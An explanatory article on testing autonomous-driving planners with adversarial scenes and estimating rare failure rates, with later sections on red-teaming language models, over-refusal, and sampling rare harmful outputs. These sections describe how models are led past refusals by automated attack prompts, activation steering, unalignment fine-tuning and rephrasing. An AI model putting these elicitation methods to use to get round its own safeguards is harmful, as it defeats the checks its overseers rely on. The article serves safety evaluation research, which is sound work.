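The Michigan team tested the vehicle at Mcity, the university's test facility, and reported a 90% improvement in safety performance. The announcement doesn't define safety performance or name a baseline, and one of its captions gives the figure as "up to 90%". A 90% fall in crashes would be more impressive compared with an algorithm trained on crashes alone than with one that had no extra training. The result supports mixing near misses with crashes but is hard to compare with results from other methods.

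Simulators can also generate near misses directly. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) describes a method that alternates between training an automated car and training a background car. The background car learns to cause near misses, rather than collisions as in most earlier work, and the automated car learns to evade it and keep driving.

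### Designing a scene to defeat a planner

In adversarial scenario generation, engineers choose what may vary, search for conditions that make a system fail, discard the implausible ones, retrain the system on the rest and test it again. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues did this in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two published planners that turn camera images into a path for the car.

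In about 96% of each planner's collisions in a test simulator, the planner had detected the other vehicle before the crash. The planners therefore needed training in responding to danger more than in detecting it.

Each new scene starts from a recorded drive. The program can change one other vehicle's acceleration and steering at every moment, and it adjusts them little by little until that vehicle reaches the planner's intended path at the same moment as the car. A simple model of vehicle motion turns these controls into a path, so the vehicle can't jump sideways.

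To make useful adjustments, the program needs a way to test how the planner would respond to each one. The planner takes video as input, and generating it for one 5.4-second scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). A single attack would need around 60 such videos. Seyam and colleagues therefore built a stand-in for each planner. They copied the part that chooses the path and trained a small network to feed it the positions of lanes and road users instead of images.

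The stand-ins were imperfect but good enough to guide the search. When a stand-in predicted a collision on ordinary driving data, the real planner's path also led to a collision 60% of the time for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive, compared with under 2% of samples overall. Each stand-in failed to predict more than 40% of the real planner's collisions, so the search probably missed some weaknesses.

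A search like this tends to find the same failure repeatedly, so the program sorts attacks into 25 groups by angle of approach and timing of contact, and keeps the closest attack in each group. For each recorded drive, the researchers then used the closest attack from all the groups.

A second program searches for the best escape from each attack, assuming the car does nothing for the first second. If no path would keep the car at least 4 m from the attacker, the program discards the scene, as it did for 15% of the attacks. This avoids training the planner on unrecoverable states, but it also removes scenes in which the car could have escaped by 3 m, so the data lacks the narrowest escapes.

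Finally, Seyam and colleagues turned 50 scenes per planner into video and trained each planner to follow the escape paths. The new scenes made up about 14% of the training examples, and the rest were ordinary driving. The search and video generation took about 100 GPU-hours per planner, while searching with the real planner would have taken roughly 4,300.

### Each planner has its own weaknesses

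Seyam and colleagues compared their scenes with 50 scenes from each of several other sources. The table gives collision rates in a simulator that puts a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the car's path.

| Scenes added to training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| The car drifts off its path and recovers | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
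| Vehicles that pass close by, aimed at no planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks designed against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks designed against this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Both planners improved most when they trained on attacks designed against themselves, but the difference was much larger for DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive improved by 15.8 points after training on its own scenes and 12.3 after training on DiffusionDrive's. DiffusionDrive gained 18.3 points from its own scenes but only 6.7 from SparseDrive's. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front of the car.

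The escape paths account for part of the advantage over scripted scenes. When Seyam and colleagues kept the scripted scenes but replaced their original instructions with escape paths from the same solver, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Attacks designed against SparseDrive gave the same rate, so for DiffusionDrive they were no more useful than scripted scenes with escape paths. The scripted scenes did have the advantage of resembling two of the test's three categories.

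This evidence comes from two planners and one simulator, and DiffusionDrive's final rate varied by several points between training runs. Each scene had only one attacker and no pedestrians or cyclists.

Engineers can look for a planner's weaknesses without designing an attacker. *RefineDrive* (2026) describes a method that runs a trained driving model on its training scenarios and simulates the paths it chooses. The method keeps the cases in which the car causes a collision or leaves the road, corrects them and retrains the model. This is simpler than designing an attacker, but it can find only the failures that occur in those scenarios.

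### How aggressive should the attacker be?

An unconstrained attacker can always cause a crash, for example by swerving into the car at the last moment, but such crashes reveal little about how to drive. *EvoDrive* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a conflict between exposing failures and keeping scenes realistic.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method called ADV-0 that makes the trade-off explicit. Let J be the total reward the driving policy earns against a given manoeuvre by another vehicle. The ideal attacker chooses each manoeuvre with a probability proportional to

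P_traffic(manoeuvre) · e^(−J/τ),

where P_traffic is how likely the manoeuvre is in normal traffic. The number τ controls how strongly the attacker favours manoeuvres that hurt the policy.

Suppose another car stays in its lane 99% of the time and cuts in 1% of the time, and the policy earns 50 in the first case and 10 in the second. With τ = 10, the attacker cuts in 36% of the time. With τ = 1, it nearly always cuts in, and with τ = 100, it does so only 1.5% of the time. In the ADV-0 experiments, an intermediate τ produced the best driving policies. At very low τ, the attacker probably overwhelmed the policy early in training, and at high τ it seldom exposed a weakness.

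Records of real crashes can also be used to check whether simulated behaviour is realistic. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) extracted the paths of 385 road users from surveillance videos of 144 crash scenes and labelled what each one did. In 83 of the 117 manoeuvres they classed as unsafe, the road user did not react at all, so an attacker that always steers towards its target would represent these crashes poorly. Stoler and colleagues trained a model to score how closely a generated manoeuvre resembles real unsafe behaviour, and used the score to choose attackers. Policies trained against these attackers had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven settings.

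### The seesaw problem

Retraining a model on variations of one weakness can leave in place an unexpected side of the same problem, which appears later, or create an entirely new problem. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, calls this the seesaw problem.

In the planner experiments, training on any of the three kinds of scene not designed against a planner slightly raised the collision rate in ordinary driving, for both planners. The largest increase was from 0.094% to 0.135%, for SparseDrive after training on vehicles that pass close by. Several of these increases are within the variation between training runs, but the rate rose in all six cases. Training on the attacks designed against each planner slightly lowered the rate.

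ADV-0 retrains the attacker whenever the driving policy improves, to track the policy's changing weaknesses. The attacker is trained to reduce the policy's total reward, not only to cause collisions, so it also finds other failures, such as a car that stalls at a junction. The table shows crash rates averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms. The last column averages the crash rates from tests in ordinary recorded traffic and against four kinds of attacker.

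| Training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes across all five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 32.0% |
| Attacks from a hand-written rule | 20.1% | 28.7% |
| Attacks chosen for likely collisions | 18.3% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 without retraining the attacker | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 with retraining | 15.9% | 24.0% |

Retraining the attacker accounted for 1.8 of the 8 points of improvement, so most of the benefit came from practising against a well-chosen attacker, even one that was not retrained. The best policies still crashed in 28.9% of runs against ADV-0's own attacker. The benefits carried over to dangerous situations found in real driving logs. With other traffic reacting to the car, the shortest time to collision averaged 0.99 seconds for these policies and 0.59 seconds for those trained only on recorded traffic.

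These research policies crash often, which makes their failures easy to find, but commercial planners fail far less. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that automated searches can still find failures in commercial planners and group them into a few underlying types. However, the searches can keep finding one type of failure and miss others, and the paper recommends training the searches on more varied scenarios.

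Practising a hazard many times may not be enough either. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes simulated drives past a large truck parked at the roadside. A standard reinforcement learner kept failing in similar ways even after extended training. The learner improved more steadily when an expert policy took over as the estimated risk rose, and the learner then trained on the expert's corrections. Like the escape paths, these corrections give the learner a good response to copy.

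### Red-teaming language models

Red-teaming means searching for inputs or situations that make a system fail. For a language model, testers can vary the wording of a request, the conversation before it, or a document that an agent reads. When they find a version that produces a harmful answer, they pair it with a better answer, retrain the model and test it again.

People are good at inventing new kinds of attack, but they work slowly. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another and a classifier to detect offensive replies, and found tens of thousands. They generated the questions with methods ranging from simple prompting to reinforcement learning, which produced questions of differing variety and difficulty.

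A program with a lower success rate can produce better training data if its attacks are more varied. Suppose one program gets harmful answers from 40% of its 10,000 prompts using five tricks, while another gets them from 2% of its 10,000 using 60 tricks. The first produces 4,000 harmful answers and the second 200. The 200 could be the better training set, because a model may need only a few hundred examples to learn to resist five tricks. The driving search divided its attacks into 25 groups for much the same reason.

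Text is cheaper to generate than driving video, and testers can keep harmful answers from anyone who could use them. They can also let agents make otherwise irreversible mistakes safely by giving them a disposable copy of a computer. If an agent deletes the only copy of an experiment on the test computer, it does no real damage, and the run becomes an example of what to check before deleting files.

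The correct response is harder to define than in driving. Geometry can show whether a car could have avoided a crash, but somebody has to decide whether a request should be refused, and people may disagree about borderline cases. If a classifier makes the decision, its mistakes become part of the training data.

Training on attacks alone can also make a model refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. If the word "kill" appears in the training data only in requests the model should refuse, the model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and retraining cuts harmful answers to those requests from 20% to 5% but makes the model refuse an extra 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the model gives 150 fewer harmful answers but refuses about 10,000 more harmless requests.

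Harmless requests that resemble attacks help prevent this. They serve as near misses because they lie close to the boundary but on the safe side. The ordinary requests in Qi and colleagues' recovery training had a similar purpose.

### What generated failures can get wrong

Generated scenes can teach a policy to brake harder than any careful driver did, but not how hard it can brake on a particular road, because the braking limit in those scenes comes from the simulator. For example, the vehicle model that Seyam and colleagues used for the attacker describes steering and speed but not the forces on the tyres.

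Simulators can also combine conditions wrongly. Li, Cao and colleagues point out that simulators usually vary physical conditions independently, so they poorly represent dangerous combinations such as poor grip, late braking and poor visibility. If each of these three occurs 1% of the time and they are independent, all three coincide once in a million moments. If heavy rain causes both the poor grip and the poor visibility, so that those two always occur together, all three coincide once in 10,000 moments.

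The program that labels the scenes adds its own assumptions. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) describes training a driving model to avoid failed paths that look similar to an expert's. The paths come from a fixed list, so the model isn't directly trained to avoid manoeuvres outside that list. The labels don't distinguish failures by type or severity. The method also measures similarity by distance, although two paths that are close together can end very differently if their timing or speed differs.

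For these reasons, improvements in a simulator need to be checked on the road, where evidence accumulates slowly. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that additional training reduced a driving model's collisions by 45.5% in an industrial simulator. The model then drove about 200 km on real roads without anyone having to take over. A system that needed a takeover every 100 km on average would still have a 14% chance of driving that far without one.

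The generated data also make danger look far more common than it is. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of real driving time, yet attacks made up about 14% of their training examples. Analysts can correct for this by reweighting the cases when estimating a failure rate, but a policy trained on the mixture may learn the inflated frequency of danger.

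Suppose a van waiting at a junction pulls out one time in 10,000, and a crash is as bad as 1,000 needless hard stops. Braking hard in advance is worthwhile only if the van pulls out more than one time in 1,000, so the car should keep going and watch the van. But if the van pulls out in half of the training scenes, a policy that treats this as the real frequency will brake hard for every waiting van.

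Training against attackers doesn't always make a policy overly cautious. Policies trained with ADV-0 completed 74% of their routes in ordinary recorded traffic, compared with 69% for policies trained without attacks. However, two planners trained with ADV-0 became safer but somewhat less efficient.

Excess caution is also easy to overlook, because a test that contains only attacks may reward it. Seyam and colleagues tried teaching DiffusionDrive to brake as hard as possible in every scripted scene. Its collision rate was 33.1%, not much worse than the 30.8% it reached when taught calculated escapes. They explain that stopping usually prevents the collision when there is only one attacker and no cross traffic. On a busy road, a car that often stops without reason could be hit from behind. To detect excess caution, developers have to add ordinary junctions and harmless waiting vans to the test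 and count the needless stops.

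## How can the probability of a rare failure be estimated?

Staged attacks show how a planner can crash, but not how often it would crash in ordinary traffic. The obvious way to estimate that rate is to run the system under ordinary conditions and count the failures, but a good system will usually have none.

### What a record without failures proves

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3. A failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 2,000 clean runs, for example, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or one failure in 670 runs.

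In 2023, 1.26 people died for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does at least as well, its developer would need about 240 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Even a car ten times as safe would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one death over that distance. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* cites a news estimate from when Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles in ten years. According to that estimate, they would have needed another 500 million miles to show, even roughly, that they caused fewer deaths than bus drivers.

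The bound holds only if the trials resemble future use and the system stays the same, so strictly, trials of one software version don't count toward the next. It also applies only to whoever was driving. If drivers make a thousand careful stops without a crash, the bound on their crash rate in such stops is 0.3%, but this doesn't limit the crash rate of a policy trained on their logs.

### The curse of rarity

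Once failures occur, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np), as in the earlier crash estimates. A system that becomes ten times safer therefore needs ten times as much testing for the same relative precision.

Liu and Feng argue that "curse of rarity" is a better name for this problem than the usual "long tail" of odd events, because the exact shape of the distribution matters little. Nobody can list all the dangerous combinations of weather, road layout and behaviour in advance, and random sampling seldom produces them.

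The rarity of safety-critical data also makes training noisier. Suppose a fraction 10^(−r) of the data is safety-critical and the rest contributes nothing, on average, to what the network should learn. Under a simplifying assumption about the size of the training signals, the variance of each update is provably at least 10^r times what it would be if engineers ignored the ordinary data. If one moment in a million is critical, that is a factor of a million. Ignoring the ordinary data removes this noise, but a random batch of 1,000 moments would still contain no critical ones 99.9% of the time, so engineers also have to make critical moments more common.

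### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does this without losing track of the true rate. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary use, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

P(fail) = Σ p(x) · F(x).

Now choose another distribution, q, in which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

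P(fail) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x).

To estimate the probability of failure, the tester draws n scenarios from q, counts each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and divides the total by n.

Suppose a van pulls out on one trip in 1,000 and the car hits it one time in ten, so the crash rate is one in 10,000 trips. A thousand ordinary runs would include about one van. If the tester makes the van pull out in half the runs, a thousand runs will include about 500 vans and 50 crashes. The tester then weights each crash by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and 50 × 0.002/1,000 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

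The method requires q(x) to be above zero for every scenario that can occur and cause a failure. This condition, like the overlap condition in offline reinforcement learning, can hold in theory and still be of little use.

Suppose a single number x determines whether the system fails. In ordinary use it follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails when x exceeds 4. The true failure rate is 3.2 in 100,000, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws for a relative standard error of 10%. The tester instead draws from a normal distribution centred at 4. About half the draws now fail, and each failure has the weight

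p(x)/q(x) = e^(8 − 4x),

which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000006 at x = 5. The relative variance of one draw falls from about 32,000 to about 4.5, so 4.5/0.1², or about 450 draws, are enough.

Suppose the system also fails when x is below −4, but the tester doesn't know this. The true failure rate doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. But −4 is eight standard deviations from the centre of the sampling distribution, so the chance that any of the 450 draws falls below it is about 3 in 10 trillion. The tester almost always gets an estimate near 3.2 in 100,000, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%. More draws would make this wrong estimate look more precise. Over unlimited repetitions, the estimate is correct on average, but only because draws below −4, which almost never appear, each have a weight of at least 26 billion.

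Sampling from a mixture with one component for each group of failures fixes this. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes centring each component on the most likely scenario in its group. If half the draws come from a distribution centred at 4 and half from one centred at −4, about 450 draws again give a 10% error, but the estimates now centre on the correct probability.

However, the tester has to know about both groups first. A common safeguard is to take some draws, say one in ten, from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, so one unexpected failure can't throw the estimate far off. But the safeguard does little to help find such a failure, because the 45 ordinary draws have only a 0.14% chance of including a value below −4.

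### Making other drivers dangerous at the right moments

Importance sampling is harder on a whole drive because other road users make many choices, and the drive's weight is the product of the weights for all those choices. Suppose the tester alters 100 choices, and each contributes an independent factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1. The variance of the product is 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or nearly 14,000. If the tester alters only five choices, the variance is about 0.6.

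*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) therefore simulates traffic that follows patterns from real driving data most of the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle nearby will make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to reduce the variance of the estimated crash rate.

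Most moments carry no danger, so the researchers removed them from the training data. In the basic experiment, this eliminated 99.8% of all steps. In a related task where the only aim was to cause crashes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data, but learned successfully when trained only on the critical moments.

The table shows how many runs it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30% either way, at 90% confidence.

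| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the test tracks, a real car with open-source driving software responded to virtual vehicles, so a collision damaged nothing.

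For the 400 m highway, the researchers checked the result against about 234 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic, where the car crashed 1.58 times per ten million runs. In the trained traffic it crashed about 20,000 times as often, and after weighting the two rates agreed. The check is good but not exact, because the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, which leaves a standard error of 16%. There were also just a few crashes of each type, so a missing type that made up 5% of crashes could easily have gone unnoticed. The track tests had no such check because driving 25 million test runs is impractical. Their precision is estimated from the spread of the weights, which did not reveal the missing failures in the two-sided example.

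One version of the training, in which the network learned from runs it had generated itself, went wrong in a similar way. The network caused more crashes as training went on, yet the crash rate calculated from its tests was too low. A high number of crashes in testing therefore does not prove that the estimated rate is right. Feng and colleagues corrected the problem by collecting the training runs with a separate, fixed policy.

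### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Splitting takes a different route to the same kind of estimate. The tester picks a score s that rises as a run approaches failure, and sets levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to the failure level L_K. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the probability of failure as a product of conditional probabilities:

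P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_(K−1)).

For a driving test, the levels might be gaps of 10 m, 5 m, 2 m and 1 m to another vehicle, followed by contact. The tester starts 1,000 runs, and 100 come within 10 m. The simulator copies those 100 situations until there are 1,000 again. Each copy then continues with different random behaviour by the other drivers. If, at each of the five stages, one run in ten reaches the next level, the crash rate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The 5,000 partial runs give a relative standard error of about 21% if the copies behave independently. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million full runs for the same precision.

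In adaptive splitting, the program sets the levels as it goes, for instance so that the best tenth of the runs always pass.

Splitting needs a score that gives early warning of a failure. A score based on the gap to the nearest vehicle does not reflect the danger from a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked van. The runs that survive the early levels will mostly be those in which the car passes close to other traffic, and the runs with a hidden pedestrian may be dropped before anyone steps into the road. The tester would again get a low estimate, with no sign that it was wrong.

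### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most probable disturbances that make a system fail. The July 2026 study *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* applied it to an automated truck. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the truck's software receives a slightly wrong position for that vehicle. At every step, the learning program chooses the position error and receives a reward equal to the log of that error's probability. If the run ends without a collision, the program receives a penalty that grows with the closest distance between the vehicles. The total reward is therefore highest for a collision that requires only plausible errors.

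The study also used diffusion-based failure sampling. This method generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains a diffusion model on them and repeats the process. The goal is to find a varied set of likely failures instead of a single best one.

More than 2,000 runs with random errors produced no collisions. After training, stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the diffusion method did so in 3.1%. Neither figure estimates how often the truck would crash. The diffusion method's errors were about as probable as the random ones, but the stress-testing errors were far less probable. The only bound on the crash rate here still comes from the rule of 3/n, which gives about 0.15% per cut-in.

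Even that bound depends on the assumed sensor errors. The researchers assumed a spread of 1 m plus 2% of the distance along the road instead of measuring the truck's sensors. They treat this spread as the worst that a safety specification would allow. A truck with better sensors should crash less often.

Stress testing can still help estimate a failure rate, because the most likely failure it finds is a natural centre for one component of an importance sampler. Stress testing can also show which failures to fix. In four of the nine collisions found by the diffusion method, avoiding the other vehicle would have required braking at more than 7 m/s², which the truck could not do. The study classes these four as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. But on average the required braking passed 7 m/s² only 0.23 seconds before impact, so an earlier reaction might have prevented some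 of the four.

### Extrapolating from near misses

If a simulator isn't available, an analyst can try to extrapolate from a pattern in the near misses to crashes. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect such a pattern because, under fairly general conditions, the most extreme values in a large sample follow one of three families of curves, whatever the rest of the data looks like.

Suppose an analyst records a million cases in which drivers on a dry road approach a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, and notes the time to collision when each driver starts to brake. A thousand drivers start braking below 1.8 seconds, 100 below 1.5 and 10 below 1.2, and nobody crashes. The number of drivers falls tenfold with each 0.3-second reduction. If the pattern continues, one driver in a million starts braking below 0.9 seconds, and one in a billion reaches the obstacle without braking.

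The crash rate depends on which of these counts as the failure. With a braking limit of 8 m/s², the failure boundary at this speed is about 0.9 seconds, so the crash rate is about one in a million. An analyst who extends the line to zero will be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Near misses can show how fast events become rarer, but the analyst needs other evidence to decide where to stop extending the line.

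The pattern may also change beyond the range of the data. Suppose one driver in a million is looking at a phone and never brakes. A million cases may well contain no such driver, and the counts at 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2 seconds would look almost the same with or without one. The extra crashes these drivers cause have a different origin, which attentive drivers' near misses don't reveal. The analyst can test the curve by fitting it to the milder near misses and predicting the more serious ones, but this checks only the range that has data.

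### Forecasting a language model's worst answers

Developers of language models have a similar problem, since they test a model on perhaps a thousand requests before it receives billions. Testing a model is easier than testing a driver in one way, because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Testers can therefore measure how likely a harmful answer was even when the model didn't give it.

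Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast the most dangerous request in a large set from a much smaller one. They call the probability that a request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, P. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log P),

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logs of their ranks. According to one of the three families in extreme value theory, the line should continue for rarer requests.

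In practice, the exponent in P shrinks by a constant ratio each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has P = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has P = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst request in 10,000 will have P = 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 will have P = 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to its starting points. If the worst in 1,000 had P = 10^(−4.5), the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.3%.

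In the main tests, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances, then measured the probability of a particular harmful reply. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on only 900 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Only 34% of the forecasts were underestimates. That share rose to 72% when the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, so ordinary requests were a poor guide to the worst ones.

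The probability of one fixed reply is only a convenient substitute for the probability of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key ingredient. The scores followed the expected line for many but not all of the substances. Both tests were limited to numbers of requests small enough for the researchers to find the true answer, so they provide no direct evidence about billions of requests.

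### Three ways to sample rare outputs

Three studies from 2026 estimate the probability of individual rare events in language models more directly, using importance sampling or splitting. They differ in what varies from one sample to the next.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the request fixed and varies the model's answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. But when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

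The researchers make harmful answers more common by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They can also have the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. The weight then depends only on those first tokens, which keeps its variance down. This approach suits models whose first few words determine whether they refuse.

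In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also keep the input fixed but study much rarer events. They retrain a copy of the model to make the event more common, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. Training uses a smooth substitute for the event, so it needs no examples of the event, whereas Angell and colleagues need some harmful answers to set up their sampler. The copy may learn one easy way of producing the event and neglect others, as in the two-sided normal example.

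Parulekar and Liu vary the input to a model that always picks the most likely next token, and estimate how often a random input would make it pick a particular token. They use splitting, with a score that measures how far the target token is from being the most likely. Text is hard to change in small steps, so they change the model's internal activations instead.

| Study | What varies | Saving over plain sampling | Check against a known answer |
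|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed request | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | 10,000 ordinary answers per request |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs for a fixed input | Over 800 times less computing for events rarer than 1 in 10 million | Independent reference probabilities for over 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs to a model without randomness | Compared with other estimators for accuracy, not with plain sampling for cost | About 4.3 billion random inputs |

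Each method can be trusted only as far as its estimates have been checked. If 10,000 ordinary answers to a request contain no harm, the 3/n rule shows only that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.03%. Angell and colleagues left requests with no observed harmful answers out of their comparison, so nothing confirms their lowest estimates, some of which are a few in a trillion.

Yang and colleagues tested rarer events, but they used models of at most 2.6 billion parameters and simple events, such as whether certain tokens appear, which made the true probabilities easier to establish. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates from GPT-2, each using 128 samples, fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference probability on average. That is impressive for so few samples, but it doesn't show that the method could find every way an agent might delete a database.

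Parulekar and Liu used the smallest models, with one to four layers. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so their reference values for events this rare are uncertain by about half. Earlier estimators that searched through possible inputs often found no triggering input and returned exactly zero. Another estimator, which recombined parts of different activations, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. The estimator that tended to overestimate scored better when the comparison penalised underestimates heavily, and a developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer it.

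### Where the ordinary probabilities come from

All these methods take the ordinary distribution of cases as given. Importance sampling uses it in every weight, splitting draws its runs from it, and stress testing uses it to judge which disturbances are plausible. Forecasts assume that future cases will come from the same distribution as the test cases. If that distribution is wrong, a better sampler makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the resulting error.

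Some errors are easy to correct. If the van really pulls out on one trip in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the crash rate in the earlier example is five times higher, and the tester can recalculate the weights without rerunning the simulations. But if the simulated road allows braking at 8 m/s² and the real one only 4, the simulator has classed some crashes as safe stops, and reweighting can't recover them. The same problem occurs when a learned simulator predicts an escape where the real car would crash.

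A simulator can produce too few or too many crashes if the other drivers in it behave unrealistically. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, explain that a simulator can underestimate crashes if it leaves unrealistic gaps between cars at a roundabout. Their own network learned mostly from normal driving, and without correction its simulated vehicles crashed far too often. They added a second network that resolves most conflicts, then adjusted the share it leaves unresolved until the rate and types of crash matched real records.

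That remedy requires real crashes. Yan and colleagues had them because they studied a roundabout with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. A junction where people drive carefully would provide few or none. Feng and colleagues' tests also covered only road layout and moving vehicles, so their estimated crash rates leave out factors such as weather.

Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows*, start from the few real failures that exist. They point out that rare-event simulation assumes a tester can generate and label as many new failures as needed. Their method instead infers the hidden conditions behind a recorded failure. In one test it used 58 observations from a single drone failure and 2,235 from normal flights. This could help engineers find out what a simulator is missing, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

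For a language model, the most important distribution is what people will ask and how they will word it. Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests resemble later ones, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model. Wording alone can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the refusal. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with a rephrasing. If one user in 1,000 chose the riskier wording, the average rate would rise to about 1.5 in a million, some 300,000 times the original estimate.

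## How should an evaluator test behaviour near the boundary?

A failure rate shows how often a system fails in ordinary use, but not how close to danger it can get before it fails. To measure that, an evaluator can start each test near the failure boundary, however rare the situation is in practice.

Suppose a driving policy takes half a second to react to an obstacle and never brakes harder than 5 m/s². At 15 m/s, it covers 7.5 m before it brakes and 22.5 m while braking, so it hits anything that appears less than 30 m ahead. If the road allows 8 m/s², the failure boundary is at 14 m. A faster and firmer response would prevent most of the crashes between 14 and 30 m, so the evaluator needs to find both distances.

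### A procedure

1. Define failure and a margin to it. Failure here is contact with the obstacle, and the margin is the braking the road allows minus the braking the car needs. Time to contact alone is a poor margin, because with one second left, stopping takes 1.4 m/s² at 10 km/h but 5.6 m/s² at 40 km/h.
2. Find out which near-failure states the training data lack. Count the logged stops at each level of braking. The careful drivers' logs end at 2.8 m/s², so the tests should cover the range from there to 8.
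3. Start the tests in those states. Place the simulated car 20 m from the van at 15 m/s instead of waiting for a van to pull out.
4. Change one factor at a time, such as the distance, the road surface or the type of obstacle. If two change together, nobody can tell which one caused the failure.
5. Run more trials where the outcomes are mixed.
6. Test recovery as well as avoidance. Start some runs after a mistake, with the car already off-centre or braking late.
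7. Include a matched safe case for each dangerous one, such as a van that stays at the junction, to catch needless stops.
8. Report failures as a curve against the margin. The policy above would fail 75% of tests spread evenly from 0 to 40 m, but only 25% of tests spread from 20 to 60 m, so a single average mostly reflects the evaluator's choice of distances.

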